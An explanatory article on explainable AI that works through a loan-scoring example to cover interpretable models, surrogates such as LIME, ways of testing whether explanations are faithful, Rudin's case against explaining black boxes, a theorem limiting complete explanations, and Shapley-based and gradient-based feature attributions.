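# Explaining machine-learning models and combining them with explicit knowledge

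## What it means to explain a learned model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Machine learning replaced most hand-written rules with patterns that a computer extracts from data, so models no longer came with a ready list of reasons. Researchers have tried to recover something like that list either by working out what a finished model does or by building existing human knowledge (an equation, a rule, a named concept) into the model so that less of it needs explaining. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models on people, and the law sometimes requires reasons. US lenders, for example, must give specific reasons when they refuse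 credit, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

Both approaches depend on what counts as an explanation, and people mean several different things by the word.

### A model that scores loan applications

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, given parameters $\theta$. In a learned model, a training procedure has fitted the parameters to data. Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are both models under this definition, though they differ in size and form.

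Take a lender with records of past loans (the numbers here are invented). For each borrower it knows the income, the existing debt and the number of recent late payments, and it knows who repaid. Training produces this score, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10 × late payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Ana earns $45,000, owes $10,000 and has one late payment. Her score is 45 − 20 − 10 = 15, so the lender refuses her.

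Following the formula takes only subtraction, but its parameters don't explain much. The 10 subtracted for late payments is there because it fitted the old records well, and it doesn't show whether late payments come from carelessness, illness or a faulty billing system. It also depends on which other features the model includes. If the lender adds savings to the formula, and people who pay late tend to have low savings, training might produce 4 instead of 10, even though late payers behave as they did before. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a medical example in which the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Neural networks are harder to explain because they may have billions of parameters, most of which act on intermediate quantities that have no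 name.

### Interpretable models and surrogates

The loan formula is an *interpretable model*, meaning that its form is simple enough for its intended reader to follow how it reaches an output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that any all-purpose definition exists, but usually uses the term for a model whose form someone has deliberately constrained, for example by limiting the number of variables. Interpretability depends on a model's size as much as its type. Beckh, Müller and colleagues point out in *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning* that people can understand a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) without further explanation, but not a large one. Even a small tree is not interpretable if its inputs mean nothing to people.

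A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret. So the three-term formula is a black box to Ana if the lender won't show it to her.

Now suppose the lender trains a neural network on the same records, and it behaves exactly like the formula except that income above $60,000 adds nothing to the score. Nobody can see this by looking at the weights, so the lender needs a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model that a separate method produces after training. A common kind is a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to the original model's outputs.

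The best-known recipe is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Applied to Ana, it would run roughly like this:

- Generate many altered copies of her application.
- Run each copy through the network and record the score.
- Give copies that resemble her real application more weight than distant ones.
- Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results.

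Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{k} w_k \, [f(k) - g(k)]^2 + C(g)$$

Here $k$ indexes the altered copies, $w_k$ is the weight of copy $k$ (larger for copies closer to the real application), $f(k)$ and $g(k)$ are the scores the black box and the surrogate give that copy, and $C(g)$ is a penalty that grows with the surrogate's complexity.

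Near Ana's income, the surrogate will show that each extra $1,000 adds one point. This is a correct *local* explanation, meaning one that covers a single prediction. For an applicant on $80,000, the correct local explanation is that extra income adds nothing. A *global* explanation covers the whole model. If the surrogate is one straight line, fitted to the network across incomes spread evenly from $30,000 to $90,000 with everything else held fixed, it will show half a point per $1,000, which is wrong for every applicant. A surrogate with a bend in it would do better. But real networks have many bends, and a surrogate that grows to match them all becomes as hard to read as the original, as Beckh and colleagues observe.

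Researchers usually grade a surrogate by its *fidelity*, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines as how accurately it imitates the black box's outputs. But *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that when features correlate, an explanation can reach perfect fidelity while using entirely different features from the black box. For example, suppose that everyone a network refuses happens to live in one district, and everyone it approves lives elsewhere. The rule "refuse people from that district" then agrees with the network on every record, even though the network never receives an address.

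Rudin thinks surrogate models have already misled people. COMPAS is a proprietary US tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race carried weight in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it. The surrogate therefore could not show whether COMPAS depends on race. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions", which seems a fair name for what fidelity guarantees.

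Rudin also makes the stronger claim that explanations of black boxes *must* be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. This argument works against any surrogate offered as a replacement for the whole model, but not against every explanation. The statement "near $45,000, each extra $1,000 adds a point" leaves out nearly everything about the network and is still true. Researchers have to test separately whether a particular explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model does.

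### Four questions in one request

Ana asks the lender for an explanation. People in her position want to know why the system refused them, whether that was fair and what they could change, as Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes. Her request could mean any of these:

- **What did the model compute?** 45 − 20 − 10 = 15, which is five points short.
- **What would change the output?** An income $5,000 higher, a debt $2,500 lower, or no late payment.
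- **Does the pattern hold in the world?** Are people with debts and late payments really less likely to repay, and are the debts and late payments the reason?
- **Was the decision justified?** Should the lender have refused her on these grounds?

With a formula this short, seeing how the output is computed also shows what would change it. With a black box, the lender can discover by trial that $5,000 more income reverses the refusal and still not know how the network combines its inputs. Some changes that would reverse a refusal are also no use to the applicant. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, imagines a bank telling someone that it would have approved the loan had they been 50 or younger. That may be true of the model, but the applicant can't act on it, whereas they could perhaps cancel a credit card.

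A factor that changes the model's output may also have little to do with repaying loans. Lipton notes that people can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This lowers their debt ratio but doesn't change their ability to pay a debt. If enough people do this, the score predicts less accurately.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not reveal how the world works. Reliability is checked by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check involves examining the process that produced the outcomes. Lipton describes a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. In the data they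 did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation would have reported that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive.

Oh and Jin accept such explanations as sources of hypotheses, which then need support from theory or experiment, and they agree that reliable tracking is enough for someone who only wants predictions. Statisticians make a similar distinction. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) contrasts predictive models, which researchers often build from the data, with models they build from a causal theory in order to test it. A lender with a stable population of customers may not care why late payers default, but it should once it gives customers advice or conditions change.

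The remaining question is whether the decision is justified. Suppose the late payment on Ana's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The refusal is then wrong, even though the model computed the score correctly, the listed changes would all have reversed the output, and late payers really do default more often. Writers disagree about how to classify this kind of error. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" for the decision to use a model at all, which depends on whether the model is reliable, fair and legitimate across everyone it affects. They put an error in one person's case under *contestability*, meaning that the person has enough information to demand that the lender revoke the decision. Górski wants a justification for each decision that sets out the facts, the rules that apply and an argument connecting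 them. Górski thinks that giving a loan applicant formulas and weights is about as useful as explaining a judge's ruling with a record of neurons firing.

But people, including judges, can give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Lipton cites hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A lender could likewise write Ana a letter giving good reasons that have nothing to do with what its model computed, so a justification can't replace knowing the computation.

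### Lipton on the meanings of "interpretability"

The four questions help clear up a long-running confusion over terms. Lipton read the machine-learning literature and found researchers using "interpretability" for several different aims: trust, the discovery of causes, good performance under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. He argued that accuracy on test data fails to capture these aims. If trust meant only confidence that a model is accurate, for example, measuring its accuracy would make interpretation unnecessary.

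The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable vary just as much. Lipton separated post-hoc explanation from *transparency*, and divided transparency into three kinds. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance a proof that it will reach a unique solution. The loan formula does well on all three. With 400 features, nobody could simulate it. If income were replaced with an engineered index that no one can put into words, the formula would no longer be decomposable, though the proof about training would still hold. So the claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not is true only for some meanings of "interpretable". Lipton concluded that anyone who calls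 a model interpretable should say in which sense.

Researchers still disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took explainability to concern a model's outputs, and 10 of 15 took interpretability to concern its internals. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain that the usual test for an inherently explainable model is still "we know it when we see it". They propose a stricter test, which requires dividing the model into parts, making a checkable claim about what each part does, and then doing the same for how the parts combine. They say explicitly that a model could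 pass this test and still be wrong about the world.

### Miller on contrastive questions

Lipton asked what researchers want from explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to ask what people in general want from them. His main finding is that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" Miller calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*.

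His example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs, and beetles have six. The program also uses eyes, wings and stingers to define a spider, but the answer doesn't need to mention them.

The foil can change the right answer completely. Ana might ask any of these about the same refusal:

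- *Why did you refuse me and lend to my neighbour?* The neighbour has the same income and debt but no late payments, and scores 25. The answer is the late payment.
- *Why did you refuse me this year, when you approved me last year?* Last year she owed $6,000 and scored 23. The answer is the extra debt.
- *Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?* She was five points short, and any of several changes would have closed the gap.

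A full list of the model's inputs and weights contains the material for all three answers, but Ana still has to work out which one she needs. Miller criticizes much of the field for treating a display of causes as an explanation. Explaining is difficult in practice because the explainer has to find out, or guess, which foil the person has in mind.

Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which describe a changed input that would have produced a different output. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the difference is clear when there are many possible outcomes but less clear when there are only two, such as approving or denying a loan.

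Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some questions, typically asked out of curiosity, are about a plain fact and have no hidden foil. The philosopher Ruben, whose criticism *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) summarises, doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. This matters little for Ana, since people tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and refusals are often surprising. A more serious limit is that most of Miller's evidence comes from people explaining everyday events and each other's behaviour. Applying it to software is reasonable but uncertain, with some direct support from user studies in which "why not?" questions were common.

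Miller also found that people expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes from many, and that biases influence which ones they pick. He adds that someone who mainly wants to win trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one. An explanation's *plausibility*, or how well it fits what the reader already believes, is therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness.

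### Developers, domain experts and lay users

The right explanation also depends on who is asking. Developers want to know what the model computed so that they can find and repair faults. Domain experts, such as credit analysts or radiologists, have training in the subject of the prediction but may know little about machine learning. They need to judge whether to rely on a particular output, and can compare it with what they know. Lay users, such as Ana or a patient, have no training in the subject and are often the people the decision affects. An explanation that suits a clinician may be useless to the patient. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, and separate the claim it makes from the evidence for that claim. Ana can understand the claim that one late payment lowered her score by ten points without being able to check it, provided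 that somebody else can.

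## Faithfulness of an explanation to the model

An explanation can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to its reader, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against conflating the two.

Suppose the lender's network takes ten points off for a late payment and eight points off for an application sent after midnight. Apart from these it uses only income and debt. Ana has one late payment, applied at 2 a.m., and gets a refusal. The lender could give her any of these explanations:

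| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Your late payment lowered your score. | Applying after midnight lowered your score. |
| **Unfaithful** | Your short time in your job lowered your score. | The length of your surname lowered your score. |

A developer would most like to see the explanation about midnight, because it exposes a fault in the network. The explanation about Ana's job does the most harm, because she has no reason to doubt it and might wait a year, apply again and get the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it carries legal consequences.

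A developer can easily produce plausible explanations by training a text generator on explanations people have written and letting it comment on a model's decisions. The training makes the text sound human, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model reached those decisions. Some common evaluations don't test for this either. Jacovi and Goldberg note in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that researchers often compare the words a method highlights with the words human annotators highlighted. This measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation will score low if the model relies on different words from the annotators.

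### Why there is usually no answer key

Anyone with access to a network can print all its weights, but for an ordinary trained model, nobody has a list of the features that mattered. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) acknowledges that the "correct" heatmaps are unknown.

Part of the difficulty is that "mattered" can mean several things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations, each of which gives every feature a number for its importance:

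| Explanation | Top two features | Error in predicting the four single removals | Score with only the top two | Score without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

A faithful explanation should have a low error in the third column, a high score in the fourth and a low score in the last. Explanation A does best in the third column, B in the fourth and C in the last. The features work in combination, so the effect of removing one feature doesn't determine the effect of removing two.

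Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single idea that leaves some details open, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. They applied this to the notices in which US lenders list their main reasons for refusing credit. The purpose of the notice supported some of the choices in a procedure that a US bank had proposed, but left others unresolved. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such choices explicit by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input and a stated tolerance for error.

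Researchers can still test explanations without a known correct explanation to compare them with, as long as the test could prove the explanation wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) emphasises this condition.

### Randomising the weights

Many explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps (also called saliency maps), which colour each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a simple test for them:

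1. Compute the heatmap for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers, then those in the next layer, and continue down until nothing the network learned is left.
3. Recompute the heatmap after each replacement and measure its similarity to the original.

A heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. A companion test compares the first network's heatmaps with those of a second network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

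Plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps barely changed as the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a network.

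With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the heatmaps after several rounds of randomisation, although the positive and negative values stopped correlating with those in the original heatmap almost at once. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a randomised network's heatmap for the original.

Passing this test is weak evidence, because a heatmap can change and still be wrong both before and after the change. Failing it is not decisive either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test also doesn't measure how much a heatmap explains. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They show which part of the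 picture the network uses, but not how.

### Deleting the features ranked highest

If an explanation ranks features correctly, removing the top ones should damage the prediction most. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) applied this idea to models that make predictions from DNA sequences. The researchers masked the highest-ranked position in a sequence, then the next, and recorded the predicted probability each time. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve is small. They also started from a fully masked sequence and restored positions in order of rank, in which case a large area is better. Some methods did relatively well, but none was best throughout.

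Deletion is difficult because something has to replace the deleted value. To delete Ana's debt, the lender could enter zero, which treats her as debt-free, or the average, which treats her debt as typical. It could also leave the field blank, but the network may never have been trained on blank fields. If the score then changes sharply, the debt may have mattered, or the input may just have been unusual. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement value.

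Researchers have tried several repairs, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews some of them. ROAR retrains the model on data with the features removed, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data, but the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Another procedure, ROAD, fills the gap with estimated values, because its developers found that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training the model on masked inputs from the start, which only helps people who control the training.

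Deletion can also miss a feature that the model uses if another feature is enough to produce the same output. If a network refuses anyone who has either a late payment or a high debt, deleting the late payment changes nothing for an applicant with both. Researchers can now also optimise explanations for the score itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this with the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. A high score then shows that the optimisation worked, but is much weaker evidence of faithfulness in any other sense.

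### Planting a known rule

Another approach is to train a model to follow a known rule, then check explanations of the model against that rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* with 720 small language models. They trained each one to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. A randomly chosen decision tree that used between one and four of the fields determined the correct answers. Some models were also trained to state the true reason after each decision, some to state a false reason based on unrelated fields, and some to give no reason.

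An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, together with the output of one explanation method, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. These are the average percentages it got right:

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Models trained to give no reason | Models trained to give true reasons | Models trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
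| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a gradient-based method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Stated reasons helped most when they were true and slightly misled the agent when they were false. The gradient-based methods helped a little in every group. Other methods that use the network's internal activity gave no reliable improvement over the ten decisions alone.

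Relevance patching was better at showing which fields mattered than these percentages suggest. For models that gave no reason, it raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But the agent also needed the exact thresholds. When the rule used four fields, every method ended between about 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

A planted rule can be used to check an explanation only if the model follows the rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) placed rules in the instructions to five models, and the share of cases in which a model followed them ranged from 33.7% to 96.5%. Zhong and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only models that matched their planted rule on more than 95% of validation inputs. A match shows which fields affect the output, but not how the network computes it. Real models may also depend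 on features that have no name and are spread across the input. Success on *Pando* therefore guarantees little elsewhere, but failures are more informative because the setting was about as favourable as an auditor could hope for.

### Rudin's argument, premise by premise

With tests this imperfect, a lender might reasonably ask whether it should be explaining a black box at all. Rudin thinks that it usually shouldn't when the stakes are high. The argument runs roughly as follows:

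1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce the first one's behaviour.
2. If it did so perfectly, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.
3. So an explanation that is simpler than the black box must be wrong for some inputs.
4. A user who can't tell whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones can't trust the explanation, or the black box either.
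5. An interpretable model is its own explanation, and usually predicts about as well.
6. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Premise 1 is the weakest, because many useful explanations don't try to reproduce the whole model. A developer may only need to know whether the network uses the time of day, and can find out by changing the time on many applications and checking whether the score changes. Merry and colleagues allow for this by calling a model explainable if some accurate representation of it is understandable to the audience and meets the purpose.

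Premise 4 is partly right. Rudin's example is a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. The lender can run both models on Ana's application to see whether they disagree. But agreement wouldn't show that they used the same features.

Rudin also raises practical problems that partial explanations don't solve. COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. With a short formula, they could see the omission.

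### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Premise 5 is an empirical claim, and much of the dispute depends on whether it is true. Many people believe that more complex models predict better, so a lender who chooses a readable model will make more mistakes. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and points out that the US defence research agency DARPA drew its well-known chart of this trade-off without any data.

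Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. A three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

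These examples show that an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black-box model, or more accurate. They don't show how often this happens, and they come from an advocate's own field of work. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that some forms of interpretability can be built into deep networks without losing accuracy. A lender can check whether this holds for its own records by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy on loans left out of the training data. A common candidate for the interpretable model is an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature.

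### The theorem of Suzuki and Wang

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a precise result related to premises 2 and 3. They showed that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. Interpretability is hard to define, so they use shortness instead, because nobody can follow an explanation that is too long to read. A model's weights, for example, are a completely faithful explanation but are too long to read. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when heavily compressed, and someone reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year.

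The theorem is this inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log(L|e_X|+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c$$

- $X$ is an input and $Y$ is the right output for it. The environment supplies both at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the AI system produces $Y$. The quantity $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$ is the *log perplexity*. It is zero if the system is certain to give the right output, and it grows as that output becomes less likely.
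- $e_X$ is a *completely faithful explanation* of what the system does with input $X$. This means a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Its length is $|e_X|$ characters, and $L$ is the largest number of bits that any character takes up.
- $C(Y \mid X)$ is the *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when given $X$.
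- $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the environment.

Expected log perplexity plus expected explanation length is at least the expected complexity of the correct outputs, up to a logarithmic term and a constant.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. A complete explanation lets a computer reconstruct the system's probabilities. A standard coding method then gives each output a label, with shorter labels for more likely outputs, so the label for $Y$ takes about $-\log Q(Y \mid X)$ bits. The explanation and the label together are enough to print $Y$, and by definition no program that prints $Y$ is shorter than $C(Y \mid X)$.

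For example, suppose an environment has one question, whose only right answer is a fixed string of 10,000 random bits. A system that always answers correctly has a log perplexity of zero, but a complete explanation of it has to contain the string, so the explanation is about 10,000 bits long. A system that tosses a coin for each bit has a log perplexity of 10,000, but can be explained in one line.

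This example also shows why Suzuki and Wang didn't use entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty. The answer never varies, so its entropy is zero however long the string is. In general, the expected log perplexity is at least as large as the entropy, so an inequality with entropy on the right would imply nothing about the length of explanations.

The theorem does not rule out partial explanations, which Suzuki and Wang recommend. They would give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. The theorem also allows an accurate model to have a short, complete explanation in a simple environment. If three rules predict rearrest as well as anything else, a court can use them as a model that is its own explanation, as Rudin wants. Someone willing to accept worse predictions can also replace a black box with its surrogate.

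The bound is also weak for short outputs. A program can always print $Y$ by containing a copy of it, so $C(Y \mid X)$ is never much larger than the length of $Y$. An output of "approve" or "refuse" takes only about one bit, so the theorem puts no real limit on explaining Ana's refusal. Explaining the lender's whole network completely is harder, because a million applications can be treated as one input and the million right decisions as one long output.

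Nobody can calculate the right-hand side for a realistic task. Suzuki and Wang think it is large for language because programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived. They leave open how short an explanation could be if it only had to be nearly faithful.

### The cost of computing an explanation

A person can follow each step of an interpretable model and still struggle to extract a particular explanation from it. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, studied how hard it is for a computer with full access to the model to find such explanations. One kind is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. For Ana, this might be "one late payment and a debt of $10,000", if the model refuses everyone with those two values, regardless of income.

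For a single decision tree, a computer can quickly find a set of features that guarantees the decision and from which none can be dropped. It can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, checking whether the rest still guarantee the decision. But the result may not be the smallest such set. Suppose Ana's late payments and debt together guarantee a refusal, and so does her income alone. If the computer removes income first, it will end with late payments and debt and miss the shorter answer. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. But finding the fewest features whose change would reverse the decision is easy for a single tree.

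Many practical systems use an *ensemble*, in which many trees vote. Even finding a set from which nothing can be dropped is hard for an ensemble, and it stays hard when every tree is small. To check a guarantee, the computer has to consider how the votes of all the trees could combine. The task is already hard for a single list of if-then rules, although such lists look at least as readable as trees. These are worst-case results. For ensembles with few trees and few branches in each, Ordyniak and colleagues give efficient algorithms for all the kinds of explanation they study.

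## Feature attribution and what a score means

A *feature attribution* divides one prediction among the input features by giving each feature a score. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rule of Thumb* that LIME and SHAP, the two most widely used methods, have more than 100,000 citations between them. If an attribution gives Ana's late payment −5, she will probably conclude that she would have scored higher without it. She is right about the lender's formula, but the same reasoning can fail with a neural network, because the attribution doesn't measure how her result would change without the late payment.

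### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members when they earn more together than separately. Applied to a model, the method treats the features as the members and the output as the winnings.

Suppose a model gives 0 with neither of its two features present, 20 with only the first, 10 with only the second and 50 with both. What a feature adds depends on which one comes first, so Shapley's method averages over the orders:

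| Order | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 20 | 30 |
| Second, then first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two features produce 20 more together than the sum of what they produce alone, and each gets half of that extra. For $p$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

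Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

### SHAP and LIME

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so somebody has to decide what $v(S)$ means. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses the model's average prediction over inputs that share the known values:

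$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

This *conditional* version is hard to estimate. In practice, software usually takes the missing values from a baseline, such as the training data, without checking whether they fit the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

This is the *marginal* version, and "SHAP" means this version below unless the text specifies otherwise.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to each feature's weight times its difference from the average, $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Suppose applicants average $50,000 in income, $8,000 in debt and 0.5 late payments, which gives a score of 29. Ana's score of 15 is 14 points lower, and SHAP attributes 5 of those points to her income, 4 to her debt and 5 to her late payment. The late payment gets −5 rather than −10 because SHAP compares her with the average applicant,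 not with someone who has no late payments.

LIME, fitted to altered copies of the same application, would give slopes of 1 point per $1,000 of income, −2 points per $1,000 of debt and −10 points per late payment. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's does produce Shapley values if it switches particular features on and off, uses one specific set of weights and drops the penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen LIME's weights by rule of thumb, so its scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

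Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and the average prediction add up to the actual prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't settle which $v$ to use. It also doesn't show that the scores answer Ana's question. It therefore doesn't prove that SHAP is the right explanation, though it is sometimes read that way.

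### Integrated Gradients

The gradient, or slope, at the input can be zero for a feature that mattered a lot. In the lender's network, where income above $60,000 adds nothing, an applicant earning $80,000 has an income gradient of zero even though their income added 60 points.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. They called the method Integrated Gradients:

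$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

On the path from an income of zero to $80,000, the slope is 1 for the first three-quarters and 0 after that. The integral is 0.75, and multiplying it by 80 gives the 60 points.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even on simple functions. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method gives each feature one half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that preferring one answer to the other was somewhat subjective.

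### Completeness and linearity

Both methods have two properties that sound like minimum standards. (For Integrated Gradients, the model also has to be reasonably smooth.) A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is *linear* if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. When $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

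For an additive model, these two properties leave no freedom at all. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature, and completeness then fixes the score at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. This compares the function's height at the input with its height at the baseline. It contains no information about which way the function is heading at the input, as three one-feature functions with a baseline of 0 show:

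| Function | Input | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x-1)^2$ | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |
| $x(4-x)$ | 3 | 3 − 0 = +3 | −2 |
| $x$ | 3 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 1 |

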